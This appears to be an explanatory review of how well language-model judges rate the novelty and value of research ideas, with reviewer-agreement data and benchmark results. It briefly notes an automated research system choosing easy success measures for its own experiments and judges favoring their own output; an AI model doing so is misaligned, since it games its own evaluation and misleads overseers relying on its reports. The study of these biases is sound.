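# How reliably AI systems judge the novelty and value of their own research ideas

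## Where AI systems judge their own research, and what they judge

An automated research system uses language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to take a research project from a first idea to a finished paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, The AI Scientist, which does machine-learning research. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) gives an overview of systems that do less of the work. Some generate and rank hypotheses for human scientists, and others search a given dataset for findings.

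An AI research system needs very little computing time to generate ideas but much more to run experiments, so it can test only a small part of what it proposes. When no person takes part, a language model chooses which ideas to test. A judge model is a language model that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects a piece of research. The judging is self-evaluation if the work comes from the judge model itself, another copy of it or the system it belongs to.

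### From idea to finished paper

*A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) divides the research process into six stages, from literature review to complete paper. Other papers divide it differently, but the system usually generates ideas, filters them, plans a study, runs it, writes it up and then reviews the result.

The system starts from a topic and writes a series of ideas, each with a hypothesis and a rough list of experiments. The model may immediately score each of its ideas for interest, novelty and feasibility, and these scores help determine which ideas it keeps. The system then checks for novelty alone by searching a database of papers and dropping any idea that looks too similar to what it finds. Retrieval means giving a judge earlier papers, or letting it search for them.

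A surviving idea then becomes a plan. Judging whether the plan is sound would be most useful at this point, before the study has used any computing time. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "first-gate" judgment. A system that goes straight from idea to code skips it and in effect approves every plan. The system may also choose how it will later measure the experiment's success, and nothing stops it from choosing an easy measure.

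During experiments, the system tries several versions of the code, a judge model picks the most promising, and the next round builds on that version. A model then selects which results to report in the write-up and interprets them. Finally, a reviewing model scores the paper and accepts or rejects it, much as a scientific conference would. That decision can determine whether the paper goes any further, and developers also use such reviews to compare versions of their system.

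The filter's mistakes are harder to notice when it rejects a good idea than when it lets a bad one through. A failed experiment may later expose the bad idea, though only after effort has been spent on it. Nobody finds out that a rejected idea was good, because it is never tested.

### Novelty, value, soundness and taste

Suppose an AI system proposes training a language model on documents in alphabetical order by title instead of in random order. The idea may well be new, but it is worthless because there is no reason to expect the model to learn any better. Ordering the documents from easy to hard would be valuable if it cut the cost of training by a third. But if another group had published that idea three years earlier, with thorough experiments, a system could spend a week rediscovering what it could have found with a one-minute search.

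An idea's novelty is the degree to which it adds something that earlier work does not contain. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, rate it on a five-step scale. A score of 1 means that every aspect of the idea exists in prior work. A 3 means that the aspects exist, but the idea may combine them in new ways or apply them in a new context. A 5 means that the idea is absent from existing work and may open up new research directions, a criterion that partly measures value. Novelty also depends on the literature, so the easy-to-hard proposal would become less novel if another group published it, even though its text stayed the same. A judge that sees only the proposal has to rely on its memory of the field.

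Value is how much an idea is worth pursuing, and it has three parts: importance, soundness and chance of success. Conferences usually call importance "significance". NeurIPS, one of the large machine-learning conferences, asks its 2026 reviewers whether others are likely to use or build on the results. Its guidelines also include an example of importance without originality. A proof that a straight line cannot separate two groups with a curved boundary between them is rigorous and matters a lot, but the result would not surprise anyone.

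Soundness is whether a planned or completed study can support its intended conclusion. Ho and colleagues apply the word only to plans, and exclude novelty, presentation and whether the hypothesis will turn out to be true. For example, if the system compares its easy-to-hard model with a random-order model trained on half as much text, the study is unsound even if the ordering works, because the extra text could explain any gain. Training both models on the same amount of text would make the study sound, but it may still find no benefit, so chance of success needs a separate estimate. The 2026 reviewer instructions of ICML, another large machine-learning conference, tell reviewers to assess soundness separately from impact, because a paper's correctness doesn't depend on how exciting it is.

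Research taste is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results when no fixed rule gives the answer. Different papers test different parts of it, so a good score on one test does not necessarily predict a good score on another. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines taste in nearly these terms but measures only the experimental part, with the problem fixed in advance. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes the choice of what to read. *rTaste* (2026) emphasizes timing and defines taste as knowing, before the outcomes are known, which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

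### Who judges whom

"The model judged its own idea" can describe quite different situations. In same-session judging, the model gives its verdict in the conversation where it wrote the idea, so the idea, the reasoning that led to it and the instruction to be creative all influence the verdict. A fresh copy is the same model in a new conversation. It has the same weights (the numbers that store what a model learned in training), and so the same knowledge and gaps, but no record of having written the idea. A different model has different weights and also lacks that record.

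Researchers divide these cases further. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verdicts given in the same reply as the work from those given in a later turn of the conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) distinguishes a fresh copy of the model that also receives the original instructions from one that receives only the finished work. A "different" model may come from the same developer, so *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates a judge's bias towards its own output separately from its bias towards the output of other models in its family.

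A model may judge its own ideas too leniently for different reasons, so results from one case may not hold in another. If the model is anchoring on arguments it has just made in the conversation, a new session should help. But a fresh copy would repeat the mistake if the cause is in the weights, either because the model favors prose that resembles its own or because it never learned of the paper that makes its idea old. Both kinds of cause can produce self-preference, which means that a judge rates its own output above equally good or better work by others. An experiment has to control for quality to show self-preference, since a strong model that ranks its own ideas first may be right.

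Using a different model as the judge keeps a model from evaluating its own idea, but the two models may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer. If two judges miss the same earlier paper and both call an idea new, the second judgment adds no independent evidence.

Researchers often test AI judges on ideas from published papers, which are plentiful and already have human verdicts. In use, the judge reads ideas that a model has just written, which may have other kinds of flaws. Khullar and colleagues raise the same concern about AI monitors, which developers often test on fixed examples and then use to check their own new actions. A system can also evaluate its own work without any model grading its own text. The AI Scientist does this by using different models to generate ideas, write code and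 produce the final review.

### Scoring a judge

Suppose a panel of experts and a judge model both score ten invented ideas from 1 to 10, with 6 or more counting as approval. The model also gives a confidence rating for each verdict.

| Idea | Experts' rating | Judge's score | Judge's verdict | Judge's confidence | Matches experts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | approve | 90% | yes |
| B | 8 | 7 | approve | 90% | yes |
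| C | 8 | 8 | approve | 90% | yes |
| D | 7 | 5 | reject | 70% | no |
| E | 5 | 7 | approve | 80% | no |
| F | 4 | 8 | approve | 90% | no |
| G | 3 | 6 | approve | 80% | no |
| H | 3 | 4 | reject | 80% | yes |
| I | 2 | 4 | reject | 90% | yes |
| J | 1 | 3 | reject | 90% | yes |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the experts', here 60%. Random guessing would score about 50%, but a judge that rejected every idea unread would also score 60%, because six of the ten ideas are bad. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the scores such strategies would get on the same ideas.

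Recall is the share of good ideas that the judge approves, here three of four, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of bad ideas that it approves, here three of six, or 50%. In a working system the false-positive rate can matter a lot, because good ideas are probably rare. If this judge reviews 200 ideas, of which 20 are good, at the same rates it approves 15 good ones and 90 bad ones, so only one in seven approved ideas is worth its computing time.

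Macro-F1 is less likely than accuracy to give a useless judge a good score. It is the plain average of two F1 scores, one for good ideas and one for bad ideas. Each F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For good ideas, precision is the share of the judge's approvals that are correct, here three of six, and recall is 0.75, so F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 ÷ 1.25 = 0.60. For bad ideas, three of the judge's four rejections are correct and it rejects three of the six bad ideas, so F1 is also 0.60, and macro-F1 is therefore 0.60. The judge that rejects everything gets 0 for good ideas and 0.75 for bad ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.375. Schopf and Färber use macro-F1 over all five steps of their novelty scale, so that the rare steps count as much as the common ones.

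Correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the experts'. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation, and is 0.73 in the table. It doesn't show whether the judge scores too generously. If the judge added two points to every score, the correlation would still be 0.73, but the judge would approve nine ideas out of ten. The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the judge's scores and the experts' (1.8 points in the table), helps to detect this.

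So far the judge has scored one idea at a time, which is pointwise judging. In pairwise judging it sees two ideas and names the better one, and guessing gives 50%. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists a third form, listwise judging, which handles a whole list at once. The table contains 24 pairs of one good and one bad idea. If the judge chose as its scores suggest, it would pick the good idea in 17 pairs and the bad one in 4, and it would have to guess in the 3 pairs where the scores tie, for a result of about 77%. The same scores thus give 60% in pointwise judging and 77% in pairwise judging, largely because the judge's leniency towards E, F and G does less damage in a comparison. But pairwise judging still picks a winner when neither idea is worth running, as when H beats J. Real pairwise choices can also depend on which idea comes first, so *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future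 Research Direction Choice* (2026) checks whether a model's choice stays the same when the order changes.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. This judge is 85% confident on average but right only 60% of the time, so it is overconfident. If it had stated 60% confidence in each of the same ten verdicts, it would be no more accurate, but it would be well calibrated overall and more useful, because its user would know to check. *rTaste* warns that an agent spends a limited budget poorly if it is confidently wrong about what its experiments will show, even if it runs every experiment correctly.

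### What counts as the right answer

The studies behind these figures all treat the experts' ratings as the truth. A reference label is the human verdict or later outcome that a study scores a judge model against, and researchers use three main kinds.

Expert ratings come from people who read the same text as the judge. They are the only comparison available for a new idea that nobody has reviewed or carried out. But expert time is expensive, so the samples are small, and a rater who does not know an obscure earlier paper will mistake its idea for a new one, just as a model might. Ratings also reflect what experts prefer or expect, which, as Jaffe and Sherburn stress, differs from what happens when someone runs the experiment.

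Peer-review records are far more plentiful. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews, and both Schopf and Färber and Ho and colleagues built their tests from them. But the reviewers read finished papers with results, while the AI judge sees only the idea or the plan. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to assess part of their collection from the plans alone. Both teams also dropped papers on which reviewers disagreed, which makes the labels more consistent but probably leaves easier cases than a system would meet in practice. The ICLR forms that Schopf and Färber used asked for a single score for "novelty and significance", so their novelty labels also partly reflect significance.

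Later outcomes include citation counts, journal decisions, the result of the experiment itself and the work a field goes on to publish. Citation counts rise with fashion and famous names as well as with good ideas. Zhong and colleagues have models write proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compare them with what the same research communities published in 2026, so a good proposal that everyone overlooked counts as a miss. Jaffe and Sherburn use the measured results of the experiments a model chooses, which is the most direct outcome but requires problems with quick, checkable answers. Ideas that nobody pursued have no outcome to record, and outcomes already on record may have been in a judge's training data, so it may be remembering them when it seems to predict them.

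## How far human experts agree about research ideas

When a judge model disagrees with an expert, the expert may be wrong. If experts often disagree about the same research, no judge can match them all, so an agreement rate well below 100% may be close to the best possible. Most of the evidence on human agreement comes from reviews of other people's conference papers and grant applications, because these reviews leave large records.

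### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent a random tenth of its submissions to two committees that worked independently. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the 2014 experiment as program chairs, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale without telling the committees, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

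| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions expected from random choice | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

A second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers in both 2014 and 2021. The 2014 sample was small, so the true figure for that year could be below 40% or above 60%, but the larger 2021 experiment produced almost the same result. Choosing papers at random would have replaced 77% of those accepted in 2021, so the committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

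Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers responsible for the papers with split decisions what had happened. In 48% of the answers, the reviewers described a borderline paper with no real disagreement. In another 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. In some cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

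Agreement was weakest about the very best papers. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers recommended for a talk or a "spotlight", about 3% of the total, the two committees would have chosen 29 and 25 papers, with 3 in common. Their agreement would have been 8% better than chance, compared with 35% better at the actual acceptance rate. This is relevant to an AI research system because it also has to pick from the top of its list.

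Grant reviewers show a similar pattern. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Part of such a gap is due to chance, because two reviewers who both reject most applications will often happen to reject the same one. The 8% figure from NeurIPS already accounts for chance agreement.

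### Agreement between single reviewers

A committee pools several reviews, so its decisions should be steadier than one person's opinion. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, measured agreement between individual reviewers using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences on OpenReview, a website that hosts peer review. They compared pairs of papers at the same conference, checking whether, for example, the scores from each paper's first reviewer put the pair in the same order as the scores from each paper's second reviewer. Excluding ties, the orders matched 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

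The method probably understates how well two people would agree if both read both papers. The two papers usually have different first reviewers, so each "preference" combines scores from two people, and one unusually harsh reviewer can reverse it. Bao and colleagues therefore treat 61% as a minimum that any reliable model should exceed.

But differences in reviewers' harshness explain only a small part of their disagreement. Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 review score into the paper's quality as all its reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. These parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so about half of the variation left after correcting for harshness was personal opinion.

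Grant applications are closer to research ideas than finished papers are, because most of the research has yet to happen. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders and found average intraclass correlations of 0.50 to 0.65, depending on the funder. This statistic is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, and 0.75 is a common threshold for "good". The paper cites earlier studies that found values between 0.17 and 0.37 for a single reviewer. At those levels, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75.

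Choosing better-qualified reviewers may not improve agreement much. Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists disagreed slightly more than general panel members, though they had expected them to agree more. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, replicated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The outcome appeared to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

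### The same scientist a few weeks later

Experts also disagree with their own earlier ratings. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-written ideas and one human-written idea from a recent paper in the researcher's field. The human-written idea was the same in both rounds, and the researchers did not know they would see it again.

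The two ratings of the repeated idea had an intraclass correlation of 0.59. A change in one person's rating had to be about 4.4 points on the ten-point scale to clearly exceed the noise. Ratings of originality and overall quality were about equally repeatable, and ratings of clarity were much less repeatable.

The evidence for a shared drift in standards is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. The researchers also gave originality, clarity and the other criteria about the same weight in both rounds. The experiment does show that individuals are inconsistent.

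Even so, a small shift in people's ratings can distort a test of an AI system. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned a judge model to the first set of ratings and used it to select the AI-written ideas for the second. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher, but the human idea, which was the same in both rounds, gained more. Without that repeated idea, the researchers could have mistaken more generous ratings for a better system. After they subtracted each person's own shift, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points, with an interval wide enough to allow a modest improvement or a larger loss.

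### Authors judging their own papers

An author's opinion of their own paper is the human counterpart of an AI system's self-evaluation. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021 to estimate the probability that each paper would be accepted. They told respondents that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. The median estimate was 70%, but NeurIPS accepted 25.8% of submissions.

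Authors who gave their paper a low probability of acceptance were well calibrated, but above 35% their predictions had no relation to the actual acceptance rate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection), so lower is better. An author who answered 25% for every paper would have scored about 0.19. Authors whom the conference had invited to be senior reviewers scored 0.33, and those it had invited as ordinary reviewers scored 0.36, so even authors familiar with the process were too optimistic. Some authors may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked to reviewers, and only about a quarter of the possible answers came in.

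Authors did better at ranking their papers than at predicting acceptance. In the journal version of the survey, authors with one accepted and one rejected paper had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time. Co-authors comparing two papers they had written together disagreed 32% of the time.

An author who disagrees with the reviewers is not necessarily wrong. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) had 1,342 authors rank their own submissions to ICML 2023, then counted citations over 16 months for the papers they could trace. The papers that authors ranked first averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those they ranked last. Among accepted papers, the authors' rankings separated highly cited from less cited work better than the review scores did. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by an author.

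A few very successful papers account for much of that difference. Among accepted papers, the median was 8 citations for those their authors ranked first and 6 for those ranked last. Authors may also promote their favorites, although the result held when Su and colleagues removed self-citations. In 2026, ICML began flagging papers whose review scores differ sharply from their authors' rankings, so that senior reviewers take a closer look. Authors can be far too optimistic about all their papers and still know something about which is best, so a test of AI self-evaluation needs to measure both overall optimism and ranking accuracy.

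### What a perfect judge would score

Suppose that in every pair of papers one really is better, and that each reviewer picks it with probability p. If their errors are independent, two reviewers agree when both are right, with probability p², or both are wrong, with probability (1 − p)². Bao and colleagues' figure then gives

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.61, so p = (1 + √0.22) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.73.

A perfect judge would match a single reviewer only when that reviewer was right, and so would score about 73%. A judge that picks the better paper with probability q would score qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), which gives these results:

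| How often the judge is really right | Its score against one reviewer |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% |
| 60% | 55% |
| 73% (as good as a reviewer) | 61% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 100% | 73% |

Because of the noise in the labels, a perfect judge would score only 23 points above guessing. A gap of a few points between two judge models can therefore reflect a large difference in skill, and detecting that gap takes a larger test. Using the majority verdict of three reviewers as the label would raise the perfect judge's score to 83%.

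The calculation unrealistically assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If every reviewer got the obvious 22% of pairs right and guessed on the rest, they would still agree 61% of the time, but a perfect judge would score only 61%. More plausibly, quality and reviewers' errors both follow bell curves, so pairs of similar quality are harder to judge. A perfect judge would then score about 70%.

Other corrections raise the ceiling. Two people who had each read both papers would probably agree more than 61% of the time. Co-authors ranking the same two papers agree 68% of the time, which gives a ceiling of 80% under the same formula. But co-authors have discussed their work, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, as the formula assumes.

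Reviewers can also make the same errors because they follow the same fashions or have the same gaps in their reading. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers by their number of references. The committees would agree perfectly, and so would be infallible according to the formula. A judge model with the same bias could score above 73% and still be worse than a reviewer at finding good research.

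The formula also applies only if one paper in each pair is truly better. Rastogi and colleagues doubt that papers have a single "true quality", because co-authors often disagree about their own work. If reviewers value different things, a judge can at best learn what most of them prefer. The 73% is therefore a rough guide. A study of AI judges is easier to interpret if it measures agreement among the same experts who supply its labels.

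### Expert opinion or later outcomes

A judge could agree perfectly with experts and still choose ideas that produce little of value. Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of the papers submitted in 2014, seven years after the conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, which is essentially zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. NIH review scores are also weak predictors of later results, according to *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*.

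This is a strong reason to score judges against outcomes where possible, but an AI system choosing its next experiment can't wait seven years for them. Citations are also a noisy measure of value. In the 2014 data, the best predictor of an accepted paper's citations was its reviewers' confidence (a correlation of 0.25), perhaps because reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which also attract more readers. Acceptance itself may also bring a paper more attention.

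Expert opinion is therefore hard to replace for new ideas, but a judge that reproduces it very consistently isn't necessarily an improvement. Cortes and Lawrence argue that it may be better for reviewers' mistakes to vary, because then no type of paper is always rejected. A single judge model that filters every idea in a research system could repeatedly reject the same kind of good idea.

Another option is to use experts who know the question unusually well. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that ordinary peer review is too random to measure the quality of AI research. They gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and had the researchers who wrote those papers grade the agents' work. Researchers who have spent months on a question can spot weaknesses that a reviewer with a few hours would miss. However, these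 graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have favored their own approach. Grading also took so much of their time that the experiment covered only two papers.

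## Asking a model whether an idea is new

The simplest way to automate a novelty check is to put the idea in a prompt, define novelty and ask a model for a score or a yes-or-no verdict. The model may get a few related abstracts, but it doesn't search for papers itself. Developers of systems that generate research ideas often use this method to filter ideas and to show that their system's ideas are good.

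Models asked whether an idea is new do no better than guessing on one test, while on another the best model is correct about 90% of the time. Much of the difference comes from which ideas the researchers chose and how they worded the question.

### Ratings on a five-step scale

Schopf and Färber built the RINoBench test around their five-step novelty scale. It contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. The ideas are human, but a language model condensed each paper into a problem, an objective and a proposed solution. To label the ideas, Schopf and Färber averaged the reviewers' novelty scores and sorted the averages into five bins. Each judge received the scale, the idea, and the titles and abstracts of about 25 papers that the original submission cited. It then gave a score and a short justification.

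Schopf and Färber tested seven models on 277 of the ideas. GPT-5 had the highest macro-F1, 17.2 out of 100. Random answers from 1 to 5 would get about 18.5. No model correctly rated any of the 15 ideas labeled 1 ("not novel"), and most answers were 3 or 4. Llama-3.3-70B's results almost exactly match those from answering 4 every time.

The judges' average error was only about one point, but an uncertain judge can keep this error low by scoring every idea near the middle of the scale. A judge that answered 3 for every idea would be off by 0.86 points on average, less than any of the seven models. Such scores don't help a system that has to pick a few ideas from hundreds.

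The models' justifications were much better than their scores. They made 86–90% of the experts' points about what already existed and 75–86% of their points about what was new, and they rarely invented anything. Schopf and Färber conclude that the models reason much as experts do but fail to turn that reasoning into the right score. The evidence for similar reasoning has some weaknesses. One language model had merged the reviewers' comments into a single justification, and another counted how many of its points the models matched. The models also usually made about twice as many points as the experts, which makes matches more likely. Two people can also list the same strengths and weaknesses but disagree about how much each one matters.

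Newer models have the same problem. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) gave the test to six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest macro-F1, at 17.1, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5 had. The answers still clustered at 3 and 4, and only Gemini 3 Pro ever correctly identified a 1 or a 5. Schopf and colleagues argue that the models' internal activity contains more accurate information about novelty than their answers do, because a simple classifier trained on it predicted the experts' scores more accurately.

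These results don't prove that models can't recognize novelty. Neighboring steps on the scale are hard to tell apart, because a "minor variation" of existing work is a 2 but an "incremental update" can be a 3. The labels also partly reflect each paper's significance and results. The papers are older than the models, so a model may remember the paper or later work that built on it.

### Scientists rating ideas based on their own papers

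Bao and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, tested judges on ideas that AI models had written. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the research question and its background from each one but left out the authors' hypotheses. One question was why borrowers who share responsibility for a loan repay more reliably than similar people who borrow alone. A pool of 26 models then proposed hypotheses to answer the questions.

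Each author received five AI-written hypotheses based on their own paper. After a short comprehension test, they rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how likely they would be to study it. In all, 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The novelty rating measured how far a hypothesis went beyond the background in the prompt, with 1 meaning it only rephrased that background. A hypothesis could therefore score high for novelty even if someone had already published it elsewhere.

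Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web, rated the same hypotheses using the same instructions. None of the models' ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability. They agreed most with the scientists on probability.

The judges' scores bunched in the upper middle of the scale, so this tendency isn't limited to machine-learning papers or to RINoBench's scale. Bao and colleagues told the judges to give a 1 or a 9 when an idea clearly deserved it, but this increased the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 points.

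A correlation of 0.35 is low, but almost every hypothesis had only one human rater, so even a perfect judge's correlation would be well below 1. If a judge measures only the quality that raters agree on, its correlation with one rater can't exceed the square root of that rater's reliability. If the scientists were as reliable as single grant reviewers (0.17 to 0.37), the maximum would be 0.41 to 0.61. The true maximum for this survey is unknown, because Bao and colleagues did not measure how well two scientists agree about the same hypothesis.

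The scientists also knew their own hypotheses, which the judges had not seen, and they rated similar hypotheses as less novel but more likely to be true. When Bao and colleagues gave the judges each scientist's hypotheses, agreement improved slightly in most cases, but Deep Research became less accurate on novelty.

The judges did better when they compared two hypotheses directly. Bao and colleagues took 5,000 pairs in which a scientist had rated one hypothesis above the other. When the judges scored each hypothesis separately for novelty, they gave the scientist's choice the higher score in only 30–43% of pairs. This is below 50% because they often gave both hypotheses the same score, which counted as a mistake. When the researchers asked which hypothesis was better on novelty, accuracy rose to 53–61%. But the answers changed noticeably when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses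 or asked which was worse.

A hypothesis's probability of being true also had about two and a half times as much influence as its novelty on whether the scientists wanted to study it. Even an accurate novelty filter would therefore miss much of an idea's value.

### Novel papers against weak ones

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Allen Institute for AI and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, posed an easier question by using only papers that reviewers had found clearly novel or clearly unoriginal. To label the papers, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 extract passages from the ICLR 2026 reviews in which a reviewer explicitly called the contribution new or not new. A doctoral student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model on 47.

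A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and ICLR accepted the paper with a rating in the top tenth of its research area. The less novel papers met the opposite conditions. This left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. The judges read the abstracts with the results removed, and their training data ended before the submission deadline.

The papers labeled novel were also the best-rated ones, so a judge could do well by recognizing strong research, without knowing whether anyone had done it before.

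Sternlicht and colleagues then made a second, mixed set. They kept the 154 novel human ideas but replaced the less novel ones with 154 ideas by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model only the name of a research area and told it to generate a novel idea. They assumed that each of the model's ideas was less novel than the human idea in the same pair.

Six models judged both sets. The standard prompt included an instruction to act as a senior conference reviewer, a definition of novelty and a warning against crediting haphazard combinations of known methods. Each model gave three yes-or-no verdicts on each single idea, and the majority verdict counted. It judged each pair six times, three with the ideas in one order and three with them reversed. An even split counted as a mistake.

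| Judge | Single ideas, human-only (macro-F1) | Single ideas, mixed (macro-F1) | Pairs, human-only (accuracy, %) | Pairs, mixed (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7 | 69.1 | 74.0 | 39.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 | 88.9 | 82.5 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 83.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 64.5 | 83.8 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 70.5 | 83.1 | 77.9 |

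Claude Opus 4.6 did best on three of the four tests. It scored 88.9 on the mixed set, approving 124 of the 154 novel ideas and only 4 of the 154 AI-written ones. On the human-only set, it approved 128 of the 154 novel ideas but also 32 of the 145 less novel ones, a false-positive rate of 22%.

GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake, rejecting 84 of the 154 novel ideas in the mixed set along with every AI-written one. A model that avoids calling ideas "not novel" on a five-step scale can therefore be too strict when the prompt requires a yes-or-no answer and warns against trivial combinations.

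Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 39.6% on mixed pairs largely because 35% of its verdicts were ties. It was also judging ideas that another copy of itself had written, so self-preference may have contributed.

### How wording changes the verdict

Sternlicht and colleagues also tried other prompts for the pairs. Two of them were nearly identical. The first said that reviewers for a top AI conference had judged one of the ideas novel and the other not, and asked the judge "to identify the one that is judged as novel". The second did not mention reviewers and asked it "to identify the one that is novel". These were the results on the mixed set:

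| Judge | Accuracy with reviewers mentioned (%) | Accuracy without (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.4 | 36.4 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.2 | 58.4 | 33.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 72.7 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79.2 | 56.5 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.8 | 76.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.5 | 40.9 | 52.6 |

GPT-5.4's accuracy went from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. GPT-5.2's accuracy changed little in this comparison, but it fell from 81.8% to 59.1% when the prompt said that reviewers had judged one idea "more novel" than the other.

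Errors in the labels would change the accuracy figures but not how often GPT-5.4's verdicts conflict. It gave different verdicts under the two prompts on 86 of the 154 pairs, or 55.8%. At most one of two different verdicts on the same pair can be correct, so whatever the true answers are, GPT-5.4's average accuracy over the two prompts can't exceed 100% − 55.8% ÷ 2, or about 72%.

The prompts differ slightly in meaning, since one is about what reviewers thought and the other is about what is true. A judge could reasonably answer them differently if it predicted that reviewers would be wrong. But a developer who wants to know whether an idea is new could easily choose either wording, and would not expect the choice to reverse more than half of the verdicts.

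Mentioning reviewers may also have given the judges a clue about who wrote each idea. Only the human idea in each mixed pair had been through conference review, so a judge could succeed by choosing the one that looked like a real paper. Consistent with this, when both ideas were human, mentioning reviewers changed accuracy by little more than a percentage point from the standard prompt, counting ties as half right. Claude Opus 4.6's 100% may therefore overstate its ability to recognize novelty.

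Writing style alone does not explain the gap. When Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea as a short plan in the same format, GPT-5.4 scored 90.3% when reviewers were mentioned and 22.1% when they were not. The content of the ideas could still have revealed which ones came from humans.

A test on human-written papers would not have revealed how unstable GPT-5.4 was. On the human-only set, the same change of prompt moved its accuracy by only about 7 points, compared with 21 for Claude Opus 4.6. On AI-written ideas, GPT-5.4 was the less steady of the two.

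The prompt's wording can also change which of two AI systems appears more creative. Sternlicht and colleagues had the judges compare ideas by Claude Opus 4.5 with ideas by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5, acting as the judge, rated Opus 4.5's idea as more novel in 38% of the pairs under the standard prompt and 67% under the prompt that mentioned reviewers. The GPT judges' results on this task moved by at most about 7 percentage points.

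### Whether the AI-written ideas are really less novel

The accuracy figures for the mixed set, unlike the finding of instability, assume that every AI-written idea is less novel than its human counterpart. This is plausible, since a model that no longer led the field wrote the AI ideas in one attempt, without reading any papers, and reviewers had unanimously supported the originality of the human ideas.

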